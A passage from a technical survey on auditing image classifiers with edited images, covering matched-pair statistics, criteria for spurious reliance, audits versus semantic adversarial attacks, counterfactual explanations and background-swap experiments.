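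### Training a network to recognise generated images

A network may be able to detect artefacts too faint for people to see. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones. For each combination of original and requested race, they used 2,500 real images of patients of the requested race and 2,500 generated ones, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

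The AUC was 0.51 to 0.52 when the requested race was the patient's own and the generator only had to reproduce the image, and 0.54 to 0.58 when the race differed. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher AUC to remnants of the original race, and conclude that the generator does not introduce systematic artefacts.

The low scores for reproduced images support that conclusion, but the scores for images with changed race are less reassuring. With 500 test images, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.03, so no single score is strong evidence, but all six scores for changed race were higher than all three for unchanged race. The edit seems to leave a faint trace that a reconstruction control would have missed, and a diagnostic model could react to a remnant of the original race as easily as to an artefact.

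A score near 0.5 also shows only that this network, trained on 4,000 images, found little difference. A larger network might find more. The test compares two collections of images, so it can miss changes to individual patients' images if the generated collection still looks normal as a whole. Ma and colleagues used only healthy patients, to keep disease from confusing the comparison, so the test can't show whether changing the race in a sick patient's image weakens the signs of disease.

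A high score would not prove an audit wrong either, because the model under test may ignore the trace that the detector found.

### Faults that can pass every check

Suppose every portrait editor makes the nose slightly narrower when it lengthens the hair, and a classifier treats a narrow nose as a sign of a woman. An audit would then wrongly attribute the nose's effect to hair length. Reconstructions would look fine because the hair stays the same length. The questionnaire asks about beards and make-up, so neither the ratings nor the regression would include the nose. A mask that covers the head would allow the change, and a new seed or a second editor would repeat it. A network trained to recognise generated images would not flag the noses, because their width would still be normal.

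Some researchers avoid generators for this reason. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or an artefact. Its method instead builds each change from the parts of the image the classifier relies on. This avoids the generator's faults, but the change may not correspond to any attribute a person could name.

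The other way is to take a second photograph instead of editing the first. Vendrow and colleagues ran a counterfactual test with real photographs of plates, although *Cultural Counterfactuals* states that such tests are impossible without synthetic images. A photographer can't change a person's skin colour in the same way, so audits of faces have to rely on image editing.

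## When sensitivity to an attribute counts as spurious reliance

Even if an edit passes every check, the auditor still has to decide how to measure the model's response and whether that response is a mistake. The same matched pairs can show a large effect by one measure and none by another.

### Counting changes in matched pairs

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 matched pairs, and the correct label is the same within each pair. The classifier is right about 900 of the original pictures. After the edit, it gets 50 of those wrong, but it is now right about 30 of the 100 it had mislabelled:

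| | Edited: right | Edited: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Original: wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The *change in accuracy* is the accuracy on the edited pictures minus the accuracy on the originals, which here is −2 points. The model got one picture right and the other wrong in 80 pairs, or 8%.

The two accuracies don't determine that 8%. Let $R$ be the accuracy on the originals, $F$ the accuracy on the edited pictures, and $P$ the share of pairs in which the model is right on both pictures. Then $R-P$ of the pairs go from right to wrong and $F-P$ go from wrong to right. With $R = 0.90$ and $F = 0.88$, $P$ can be anything from 0.78 to 0.88, so correctness could have changed on as few as 2% of the pairs or as many as 22%. For this reason, *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can tell original photographs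 from edited ones, reports $P$ alongside the two accuracies. A detector that always answers "real" is right about every original but wrong about every edited picture, so its $P$ is zero.

The flip rate in this example is at least 8% and could be as high as 15%, because the classifier may also have switched from one wrong label to another on some or all of the 70 pairs it got wrong both times. A high flip rate is a bad sign only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful combinations of image and text with minimally edited harmless ones, so a perfect model would flip on every pair. Because a model can also flip the wrong way, calling the harmful version harmless and the harmless one harmful, the study also reports how often both answers are right.

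The change in confidence can be *signed* (confidence after the edit minus confidence before) or *absolute* (the size of that difference, ignoring its sign). Both capture changes that the flip rate misses.

Overlooking score changes that don't flip the label matters most when a model uses several spurious features at once. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to its score for "cow" if it sees the animal's body, 2 if it sees grass and 2 if it sees a fence, and subtracts the same amount for each one that is missing. It answers "cow" if the total is above zero. A cow on grass beside a fence scores 7. Replacing only the grass or only the fence lowers the score to 3, which doesn't flip the label, but replacing both lowers it to −1, which does. On images like this, an auditor who edits one attribute at a time would find a flip rate of zero for both grass and fence, although each edit lowers the score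 by 4 points. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that this can happen in a simplified linear model and observes it in deep networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts.

### Is the change larger than chance?

If the edit had no systematic effect, each of the 80 pairs on which correctness changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the auditor would expect about 40 each way. McNemar's test compares the actual split with that expectation. If $b$ pairs go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

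$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{80} = 5.0$$

Chance produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20 and above 5.0 about one time in 40. The formula doesn't use the 920 pairs on which correctness stayed the same. If an auditor ignored the pairing and treated 90% and 88% as results from two unrelated sets of pictures, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.

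Suppose the auditor runs a reconstruction control, and correctness changes on 3% of the pictures although no attribute has changed. The pipeline itself is then responsible for some of the 8%. Its effect on accuracy depends on the direction of those 30 changes. If 15 pictures go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy on the reconstructions is still 90%, and the 2-point fall comes from changing the attribute. If 25 go from right to wrong and only 5 the other way, accuracy on the reconstructions is 88%, the same as on the edited pictures, so changing the attribute causes no further fall. The auditor should therefore repeat McNemar's test, comparing the edited pictures with the reconstructions instead of the originals.

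You can't tell from net accuracy on the reconstructions how many of the model's outputs changed. In LANCE's results, ResNet-50 had the same accuracy on the reconstructions as on the originals. But the share of photographs with the correct category among its five best guesses rose from 95.83% to 96.18%, so reconstruction had changed the model's output on at least some of them.

Models that write answers can also change their answer when the input stays the same, since many of them choose their words partly at random. A flip rate means little without a baseline for this variation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it in language-model agents that make clinical decisions from written descriptions of patients. When they ran the same description repeatedly, the agent's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, and the figure ranged from 2.5%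 to 23.7% across six models.

A flip rate no higher than the baseline doesn't show that the attribute has no effect, however. If a model answers "yes" with probability $p_0$ to the original and $p_1$ to the edited version, the expected flip rate is

$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\bigr] + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The bracket contains the rates at which two runs on the same version of the image give different answers, and a real effect adds only the square of the change in probability to their average. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, the same as between two runs on the unedited image. The flip rate therefore can't be used to detect this effect, but McNemar's test could detect it, given enough pairs, because more answers would change from "no" to "yes" than from "yes" to "no".

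A model may also react to any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in written medical questions, and a language model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed in 14.1%. Gender may still have had some influence, but these results are not evidence that the model relied on gender in particular. Its sensitivity to rewording is a separate problem. The same method did find a gender bias in a test that assigned occupations to short biographies.

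The equivalent for pictures is a *placebo edit*, a similar change that should not matter. To test whether a classifier relies on the water behind a bird, for example, an auditor could replace the lake with a forest and, as a placebo, replace it with another lake. Alavi recommends placebos of the same kind as the edit, because almost any large edit changes the output on pictures about which the model was unusually confident or unsure.

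### Noise and absolute changes

Average absolute changes need a baseline even if the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the model's confidence. Suppose an editing pipeline raises confidence by 0.04 on half the pictures and lowers it by 0.04 on the others, whatever the edit. The average signed change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.04, and testing more pictures would not bring it closer to zero. The auditor has to compare the average absolute change from an attribute edit with the average from reconstructions or placebo edits.

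Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove a related result about gaps in accuracy between groups. By Jensen's inequality, noise makes the measured gap larger, on average, than the true gap. If a classifier is 90% accurate for each of two groups, the true gap is zero, but an auditor who tests 50 pictures from each group will measure a gap of nearly 5 points on average. With 1,000 pictures from each, the average measured gap will be about 1 point. In their example with real data, gaps that looked statistically significant by the usual measures were no longer significant after they corrected for this.

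### Effects that cancel

Suppose a gender classifier treats short hair as a sign of a man, and an auditor edits 500 portraits of women and 500 of men to shorten the hair. The classifier's confidence in the correct label falls by 0.1 for the women and rises by 0.1 for the men, so the average signed change is zero. If 40 predictions for women become wrong and 40 for men become right, accuracy doesn't change either, and McNemar's statistic is (40 − 40)²/80 = 0. An auditor who looked only at these figures could conclude that hair doesn't matter to the classifier, although it relies on hair for both groups.

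Testing each group separately reveals the effect, since 40 changes in one direction and none in the other give a statistic of 40. Measuring confidence in the label "man" for everyone also reveals it, because that confidence rises by 0.1 in both groups. But an auditor has to think of the right groups or the right label first. The absolute change in confidence is at least 0.1 even if no one thinks to separate men from women, so it is worth reporting alongside the signed change, which shows the direction and is less sensitive to noise.

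### Three reasons to call a dependence spurious

None of these measures can show that a model is wrong to depend on an attribute. Yang and colleagues say that their method assesses sensitivity, not whether the sensitivity is appropriate.

Researchers give various reasons for calling a dependence inappropriate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by the reasons given in them. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not hold for new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Only 4% relied on a causal definition. Some papers gave several reasons.

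The three most common reasons correspond to three criteria that an auditor can apply:

- *Meaning*: the attribute is not part of what makes the label correct.
- *Deployment*: relying on the attribute causes errors where people use the model.
- *Fairness*: using the attribute is unfair or unlawful.

Whether a person would use the cue is a weaker test of spurious reliance, because people use context too. Bell and Wang also point out that developers often want a system that does better than people or avoids their biases.

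The definition of a spurious feature given at the start uses the meaning criterion. A dependence can meet that definition without being a fault that anyone needs to correct. The criteria often disagree:

| Cue and label | Outside the label's meaning? | Causes errors in use? | Unfair or unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker, "pneumonia" | Yes | Yes, at other hospitals | Possibly |
| Natural fur colour, "howler monkey" | Arguable | Rarely | No |
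| Crosswalk, "pedestrian" | Yes | Few, but dangerous ones | Possibly |
| Facial hair, "man" | Depends on the definition | For a few people | Possibly |
| Apparent gender, "nurse" | Yes | Fewer than it prevents | Yes |
| Usual background, "cow" | Yes | Depends on the use | No |

The pneumonia detector's reliance on the metal marker is the easiest case to call spurious. Technicians place the marker in the corner of the X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. It has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, and predictions based on it fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

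### When context helps

For some labels, the meaning criterion, applied strictly, rules out almost everything a model could use. Being a teacher is a matter of employment, which is not visible in a photograph. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP uses classrooms to recognise teachers, and a classroom may be the best evidence in the picture. The criterion also depends on which labels are available. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish. The man is irrelevant only because ImageNet has a category for tench but none for anglers.

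Context can also make a classifier more accurate. If the object is small, blurred or partly hidden, the background adds information, so a model that ignores the background will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Alavi includes this loss of accuracy in the theory, where shortcuts carry extra information whenever the object is an imperfect cue.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object is absent. About 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds clearly show a bird feeder. A classifier that is slightly more confident about a hummingbird next to a feeder is using context much as a birdwatcher would. But four ImageNet classifiers also assigned the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders with no hummingbird in them. Neuhaus and colleagues found these pictures on the web,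 and an auditor could also make them by removing the bird from a photograph. That edit changes the correct label, so it isn't an attribute edit, but it tests whether the context alone can trigger the label, which attribute edits don't.

### Hard cases

Prabhu and colleagues count purple fur on a howler monkey among LANCE's failed edits because the colour doesn't fit the label. Real howlers are not purple, so a classifier that becomes less confident after this edit is unlikely to make mistakes in use because of it. Although a howler dyed purple would still be a howler, lower confidence is reasonable because the picture might show a toy. Changing black fur to red is a better test, since both colours occur in nature.

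The decision matters more if a team then trains the model to ignore the edit. In Alavi's simplified model with noise-free training data, one accepted edit among 1,000 training examples was enough to reduce accuracy to zero on the worst group of test examples, if that edit had changed the object itself but kept the old label. Regularisation, which stops a model from fitting every example exactly, made the model more tolerant of such mistakes.

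Li and colleagues also found that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. People are pedestrians wherever they cross, so the crosswalk is spurious by the meaning criterion, although it is useful evidence. Suppose a blurred shape's appearance is four times as likely if it is a person as if it is not. On a crosswalk, where half of blurred shapes are people, the probability that this one is a person is 80%. Elsewhere on the road, where a tenth of them are, it is 31%. Both probabilities are correct, but a detector that reports a pedestrian only above 50% will miss the person who crosses elsewhere, where a driver is also less likely to expect anyone. Lowering the threshold to 30% would catch both people but cause more false alarms. Whether the reliance is acceptable therefore depends on how dangerous a missed pedestrian is compared with unnecessary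 braking, which the flip rate doesn't measure.

If "man" means what a casual observer would say about the picture, as in Balakrishnan's study, a beard helps determine the label, and adding one to a woman's portrait may change the correct answer. If the label means the gender that people give for themselves, a beard is only a correlated cue. It works for most people, but most of the errors would fall on women with facial hair. Whether that disparity is unlawful depends on the country and on what the label is for.

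Hair length raises the same difficulty. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 celebrity portraits to see how often classifiers changed their predictions. It assumes that hair length is correlated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. If the attribute is gender, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably object, since they think conventions such as hair length are part of what gender is. On their view, a classifier that uses hair length would be using gender, even if changing the rest of the face didn't affect its predictions.

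Under the fairness criterion, reliance on a cue can count as spurious even if the cue improves accuracy. Most nurses are women, so a classifier that treats a feminine appearance as evidence for "nurse" may be right more often than one that doesn't, for as long as most nurses are women. But it would mislabel male nurses more often because they are men.

Bell and Wang note that papers which object to correlations that fail on new data seldom specify which data they mean. No model can work on every possible set of images, so the auditor has to say where people will use it. Suppose moving cows from pasture to a beach lowers a classifier's accuracy by 30 points. If one cow photograph in 1,000 shows a beach, a program that sorts holiday pictures loses 0.03 points of accuracy on cows, which doesn't need fixing. But if rails and gravel cause the same 30-point drop in a system that warns train drivers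 of cows on the line, nearly the whole loss applies, because almost all the cows it needs to detect are on the line.

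## Average-case audits and worst-case attacks

The measures described so far assume that the auditor chooses the edits without looking at the model's answers. In a *worst-case attack*, the attacker uses those answers to search for a permitted edit that makes the model fail on a given image. The two approaches can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more, even with the same set of edits.

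### One set of edits, two formulas

Let $T$ be the set of permitted edits, all of which leave the correct label unchanged. Let $F(x,t)$ be 1 if edit $t$ changes the model's label for image $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor estimates the average of $F$ over images and over edits drawn from some distribution $D$:

$$\text{audit} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\bigl[F(x,t)\bigr]$$

An attacker takes the maximum over edits for each image, and only then averages over images:

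$$\text{attack} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{t\in T}F(x,t)\Bigr]$$

The audit formula gives the flip rate. The attack formula gives the share of images for which at least one permitted edit can flip the model's prediction. Only the audit depends on $D$, which the auditor has to choose. For example, $D$ can make all edits equally likely, or make each edit as common as it is where people use the model.

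Suppose $T$ contains 20 equally likely edits, and three models each have a flip rate of 3%. In the model with *scattered flips*, each edit flips each image with probability 3%, independently of the other edits. An image survives all 20 edits with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$, so an attacker can flip about 46% of the images. In the model with *fragile images*, every edit flips the same 3% of images, and an attacker can flip only those. In the model with *one bad edit*, a single edit flips 60% of the images and the other 19 flip none, so an attacker can flip 60%.

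| | Scattered flips | Fragile images | One bad edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over all edits | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Images that at least one edit flips | 46% | 3% | 60% |
| Images that more than 5% of the edits flip | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Images that more than 10% of the edits flip | 2% | 3% | 0% |

A flip rate of 3% over 20 edits means an average of 0.6 flips per image. An attacker can flip 60% of the images if every flip falls on a different image, but only 3% if the flips are concentrated on as few images as possible. An auditor therefore can't determine from the flip rate where in that range a model lies. The range widens with more edits, and with 100 an attacker could flip 95% of the images if the flips are scattered at random, but still only 3% if they are concentrated.

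An auditor who reports the flip rate of each edit separately would find the one bad edit, since its rate is 60% and the others are zero. These rates don't distinguish scattered flips from fragile images, because every edit has a rate of 3% in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to apply several edits to each image and count how many flip it.

### Tolerating a few failures

The last two rows of the table use a measure between the average and the maximum. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a model *probabilistically robust* on an image if it gives the right answer under most permitted changes. They choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as a failure if the share of changes that cause an error exceeds it. In terms of flips, the failure rate is

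$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{P}_{t\sim D}\bigl[F(x,t)=1\bigr] > \rho\,\Bigr]$$

With $\rho = 0$ and a finite list of edits, this is the attack formula. As $\rho$ rises, isolated flips stop counting. At a tolerance of 10%, the model with scattered flips does better than the one with fragile images, although an attacker can flip fifteen times as many of the first model's images.

Robey and colleagues developed the measure for training, as an alternative to training a network on the worst change to each picture. That approach tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and they argue that it overcompensates for a few rare changes. They tested their method on small photographs with slightly altered pixels, measuring how often a network was right on at least 99% of the permitted changes, and it beat the others by six percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)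 notes a similar, older idea in control theory, where engineers accept a requirement that holds with high probability.

Ignoring a small share of changes makes sense when the changes are patterns of pixel noise, since nobody cares about any particular pattern. It is riskier with attribute edits. In the model with one bad edit, a tolerance of 5% reduces the failure rate to zero, although that edit flips the prediction for most images. If the edit darkens a person's skin, the tolerance hides the main finding. An auditor can avoid this by setting the tolerance within each attribute, for example over many ways of darkening the skin, instead of over a mixture of attributes.

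### Semantic attacks

The earliest attacks on neural image classifiers changed pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. In 2019, several teams began to search instead for visible changes that would fool the models, such as adding glasses to a face. They called these attacks *semantic* because the changes have a meaning that a person can name. They wanted to find out whether systems such as face recognition and self-driving cars can cope with everyday variation, which tests with invisible noise can't show.

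Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, tested a classifier that labels faces "male" or "female" and was right on 99.7% of ordinary test portraits. They connected it to a face editor with adjustable attributes and used the classifier's internal calculations to guide the adjustments towards a wrong answer. For comparison, they also made ten random edits of each face and kept the worst. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 500 portraits, in percent:

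| Edited attributes | After the search | After the worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52 | 89 |
| Age | 35 | 96 |
| Nose shape | 14 | 90 |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1 | 81 |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour (another editor) | 70.4 | 32.8 |

The row for age shows how much the two approaches can differ on a real network. If the worst of ten random edits causes an error on 4% of the faces, a single random edit causes an error on 0.4% to 4% of them. An auditor who drew age edits at random would have called the classifier robust, but the search led to errors on 65% of the faces. This comparison assumes that the search stayed within the same age range as the random edits.

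In the last row, random edits did more damage than the edits found by the search. The most damaging edit in a range must do at least as much damage as the worst of ten random edits from that range, so the search must have missed many failures. Some of the random edits may also have changed the correct answer, since adding a moustache can make a woman's face look like a man's.

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edited photos of faces one attribute at a time to make face recognition software mistake one person for a particular other person. It chose from 17 attributes that don't change a person's identity, such as expression and hair colour. The edited photos succeeded 67.7% of the time against a commercial service that had not been used in the search for edits. The same paper also made a street-scene model overlook a pedestrian by inserting another object nearby.

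It is hard to tell from Qiu and colleagues' results how robust networks are to each attribute, although they presented the method as a way to analyse this. The final picture is a blend of the original and the edited face, and the search can set the blend separately at each location inside the generator. This worked better than turning the attribute up or down, but it also means that an attack based on blond hair may succeed through patterns that have little to do with blondness.

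Searching for edits that fool the model also turns up the editor's mistakes. Suppose that 1% of edits accidentally change the correct label or add something that confuses the model, and that these accidents are independent. They add at most one percentage point to an audit's flip rate. But an attacker who tries 20 edits per image will get at least one accident on about 18% of images, and will keep it because it changes the model's answer. A person therefore has to check an attack's images even more carefully than an audit's.

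### Searching along named attributes

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, combined a search with a ranking of attributes. The user lists attributes, such as "bangs" or "lipstick", and CLIP and a face generator turn each one into a latent direction with an adjustable strength. The system repeatedly changes the strengths, within a fixed limit, to push the classifier towards the opposite label. Two penalties preserve the picture's overall structure and the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. For instance, a classifier that detects glasses should not fail because the system removed the glasses.

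To compare attributes, Luo and colleagues run the search along one direction at a time. If $f$ is the classifier's output and $\hat x_i$ is the most damaging version of $x$ that the search finds by changing attribute $i$ alone, the sensitivity to that attribute is

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(\hat x_i)\bigr|$$

This score takes the approximate maximum effect over edit strengths for each image, then averages over images. It can reveal an effect that appears only at some hair lengths, which an auditor who tried one fixed length might miss. But it measures each attribute at its most harmful strength, so a rare haircut can outrank a common one that causes more errors in use. The published charts also rescale the scores, so they show which attributes matter most to a classifier but not how much any of them matters.

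Luo and colleagues tested their method on classifiers trained to rely on a known attribute. For one classifier, they selected 10,000 portraits of young people with bangs and 10,000 of older people without, but only 100 of each of the other two combinations. A network trained to judge age on these pictures should rely heavily on bangs, and bangs came out as the most influential attribute. With a different editor, trained on labelled attributes, bangs again came out first and the other attributes scored lower. Luo and colleagues suggest that this editor separates attributes better. If so, part of the sensitivity measured with their own method for the other attributes comes from edits that change several attributes at once.

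The search could also change several attributes at once. For a classifier of apparent age, the flip rate was 62% with five attributes. Adding beards raised it to 72%, then smiling to 87% and lipstick to 91%, and a longer search raised it to 93%. The classifier was the same throughout. In an audit with randomly chosen edits, the flip rate estimates a fixed quantity, but here it depends on how many attributes the search may use and how long it runs. Two such rates are comparable only if both searches had the same limits on both.

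The search doesn't always reach the maximum either. Adding lipstick to the attributes it could edit lowered the flip rate for a lip-size classifier from 96% to 94%. Allowing more edits can't lower the maximum on the same images, but some of the drop may be chance, because the system generates its faces at random.

### The smallest change that flips the label

A *visual counterfactual explanation* is a picture that shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. "Counterfactual" has a different meaning here than in an audit. An auditor decides which attribute to change and observes the answer, whereas the maker of an explanation decides on a new answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

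$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

Here $h$ gives the model's label and $d$ measures the distance between two pictures. The correct label may change too, as when a smiling face becomes serious, so a person has to look at what changed. Prabhu and colleagues contrast this with their system, LANCE, which changes parts of the picture that should not matter to the task. But explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to list.

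The formula has a well-known defect, which Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterFlow*. Its solution is an adversarial example, a picture altered just enough to fool the model, often by invisible noise. Researchers who generate such explanations therefore also require the new picture to be a plausible member of the new category, and they use an image generator to enforce this.

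Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a plausible explanation may still exploit a quirk in one network's weights that has little to do with how the network usually decides. To detect this, they trained a second network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and checked whether each explanation also changed the second network's prediction. They also tested whether the explanations helped to repair the classifier, by having a simulated user with perfect knowledge sort them and then training the classifier on the results.

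One of their test classifiers recognised smiles, and they had planted a shortcut by adding a copyright tag to the training pictures so that it correlated with smiling. The table compares three existing methods with their own, called SCE, in percent:

| Method | Pictures flipped | Flips that also worked on the imitation | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
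| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |

DiME changed the classifier's prediction on almost nine in ten images, but its edited images were of little use for removing the shortcut. The comparison with the imitation favours SCE because SCE searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier. The repair test doesn't have that bias and gives the same ranking of the four methods. Repair would probably work less well with real users, who make mistakes.

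SCE also produces several explanations for one picture and forces them to differ. For a classifier of blond hair trained on celebrity portraits, SCE changed the answer either by darkening the hair or by altering features that make a face look male or female, for example by adding a beard. So the classifier was using apparent gender as evidence of hair colour, a plausible result of training on a collection with few blond men. A method that stops at the smallest edit that changes the answer might have only darkened the hair and missed this shortcut.

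Later evidence supports using such pictures to repair classifiers. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a spurious feature, in tests with little data and very strong correlations. Retraining on counterfactual explanations improved the classifiers most consistently. The other four methods need labels marking which training pictures contain the spurious feature, and an automatic tool for producing those labels often performed poorly. Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

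Some explanation methods would hide a shortcut from an auditor. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalise changes to spurious features during the search. They accept that a classifier may rely on such features, but argue that changing them seldom gives a meaningful or useful explanation. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what to change in the world. But for the blond-hair classifier, a method that held apparent gender fixed would only darken the hair, and the classifier would seem to work as intended.

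*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* takes the opposite view for audits of diagnostic models. An auditor needs to know if a small change that looks nothing like disease makes a classifier report a tumour, and a filter for realistic pictures could remove that example. The paper therefore favours the picture closest to the original that the classifier labels as diseased over the most realistic one. This finds more kinds of failure, but some may be quirks of the sort that Bender and colleagues try to screen out, and a hospital's scanner might never produce them.

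### When to search and when to sample

An attacker can prove that a failure exists with one picture, provided a person confirms that the label is still correct. Random sampling often misses rare failures. If none of 1,000 random edits flips the label, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate a system that handles a million pictures a day would fail on 3,000 of them.

If the set of edits is small enough to try them all, the attack formula also gives an upper limit on how often an adversary can succeed. In the model with fragile images, nobody can cause a flip on more than 3% of the images by choosing among those 20 edits. Most attributes vary continuously, though, so an attacker can only search. The worst case is at least as bad as whatever the search finds, but it could be worse, so a failed search doesn't show that the model is safe, as the last row of Joshi and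 colleagues' results illustrates.

An audit is better for deciding what to fix because it measures how large each attribute's effect is and how often it occurs. A search that combines five attributes to fool a classifier doesn't show whether one would have been enough. Its success rate also doesn't predict how many errors people will encounter, since few faces combine the age, complexion and nose most likely to fool the classifier.

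The maximum matters when someone can choose pictures to fool the model, as when a person trying to unlock someone else's phone tries on glasses until one pair works. Seals in front of a wildlife camera don't choose their background to fool the model, so the average matters more, provided that $D$ resembles the places where seals lie. If the one bad edit in the example were snow, a flip rate of 3% over 20 kinds of scenery would be a poor guide to the model's performance in winter.

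### How selection turns an audit into a search

An audit can become a search after the fact if the auditor tests many edits and reports only those with the largest effects. In the LANCE study, Prabhu and colleagues say they want pictures that are especially challenging for a given model, but their system makes its edits without using the model under test, so the drop in accuracy they report is an average over edits. Their finding about huskies and dog sleds, however, is selected, because they show only the groups of word changes with the largest effects.

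The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Suppose an auditor tests 200 groups of edits on 10 images each, and every group has a true flip rate of 3%. Each group has about a 3.4% chance of two or more flips, so on average about seven groups will have an observed flip rate of at least 20%. A report that presented these seven as the model's weaknesses would be wrong, because they differ from the other groups only by chance. The problem is worse when groups are small, and LANCE's 781 edited images cover 15 categories, or about 52 per category before any further grouping.

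Held-out images correct the error. The auditor chooses the groups using some of the images, then makes the same edits on the rest and reports only the new result. With 100 new images per group, the seven groups will show about three flips each, and the apparent weaknesses will disappear. A group with a true flip rate of 20% would show about 20 flips. All edits of one photograph have to stay on the same side of the split, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

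A result that survives this test is still the worst of 200, so the auditor should report how many groups they examined and the average effect across them. Otherwise readers may take an extreme case for a typical one. Testing on held-out images also doesn't remove entanglement, and a search for the largest effects is likely to pick out edits whose effects entanglement has inflated.

Selection can also spoil comparisons between models. Suppose two models each change their answers on a random 3% of edited pictures, independently, and a team keeps only the pictures on which the first model's answer changed. The second model would keep its answer on 97% of these pictures and the first on none, although the two are equally robust. To compare them fairly, the team would have to choose the edits without using either model's answers, or run an equally long search against each.

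## What edit audits found in object classifiers

Replacing a photograph's background doesn't change what the object is, so the background is a natural attribute to audit first. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They used an automatic tool to cut out the main object, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. They removed the original object from a background by covering it with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They avoided neural inpainting because a network that has learned that insects sit on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

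Pasting leaves rough edges, which can cause errors of their own. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two versions of each picture. In one, the new background came from another photograph of the same category, so a dog stood where some other dog had stood. In the other, it came from a category picked at random. Both versions have rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them, the *background gap*, measures how much the network relies on the usual kind of background. The table shows accuracy for the least and most accurate networks in each group, in percent:

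| Network | Original | Same-category background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, least accurate | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet, most accurate | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| Trained on the nine categories, least accurate | 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| Trained on the nine categories, most accurate | 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 |

Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the best ImageNet network tested by 19.2 points, but even backgrounds from the object's own category lowered it by 11.4. The 7.8-point gap measures the network's reliance on background, which an auditor using only random backgrounds would have put at 19.2 points. Networks trained only on the nine categories had larger gaps, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Neither finer categories nor more training images changed the gap much.

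In the same study, one network labelled about 35% of the test photographs correctly but failed when the same object stood on a random background. This figure includes errors caused by the pasting, because it isn't measured against the same-category version. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's category. This is a worst-case figure, found by trying many backgrounds on each object. The most misleading insect background fooled the network on 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

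### Backgrounds that suit the object less and less

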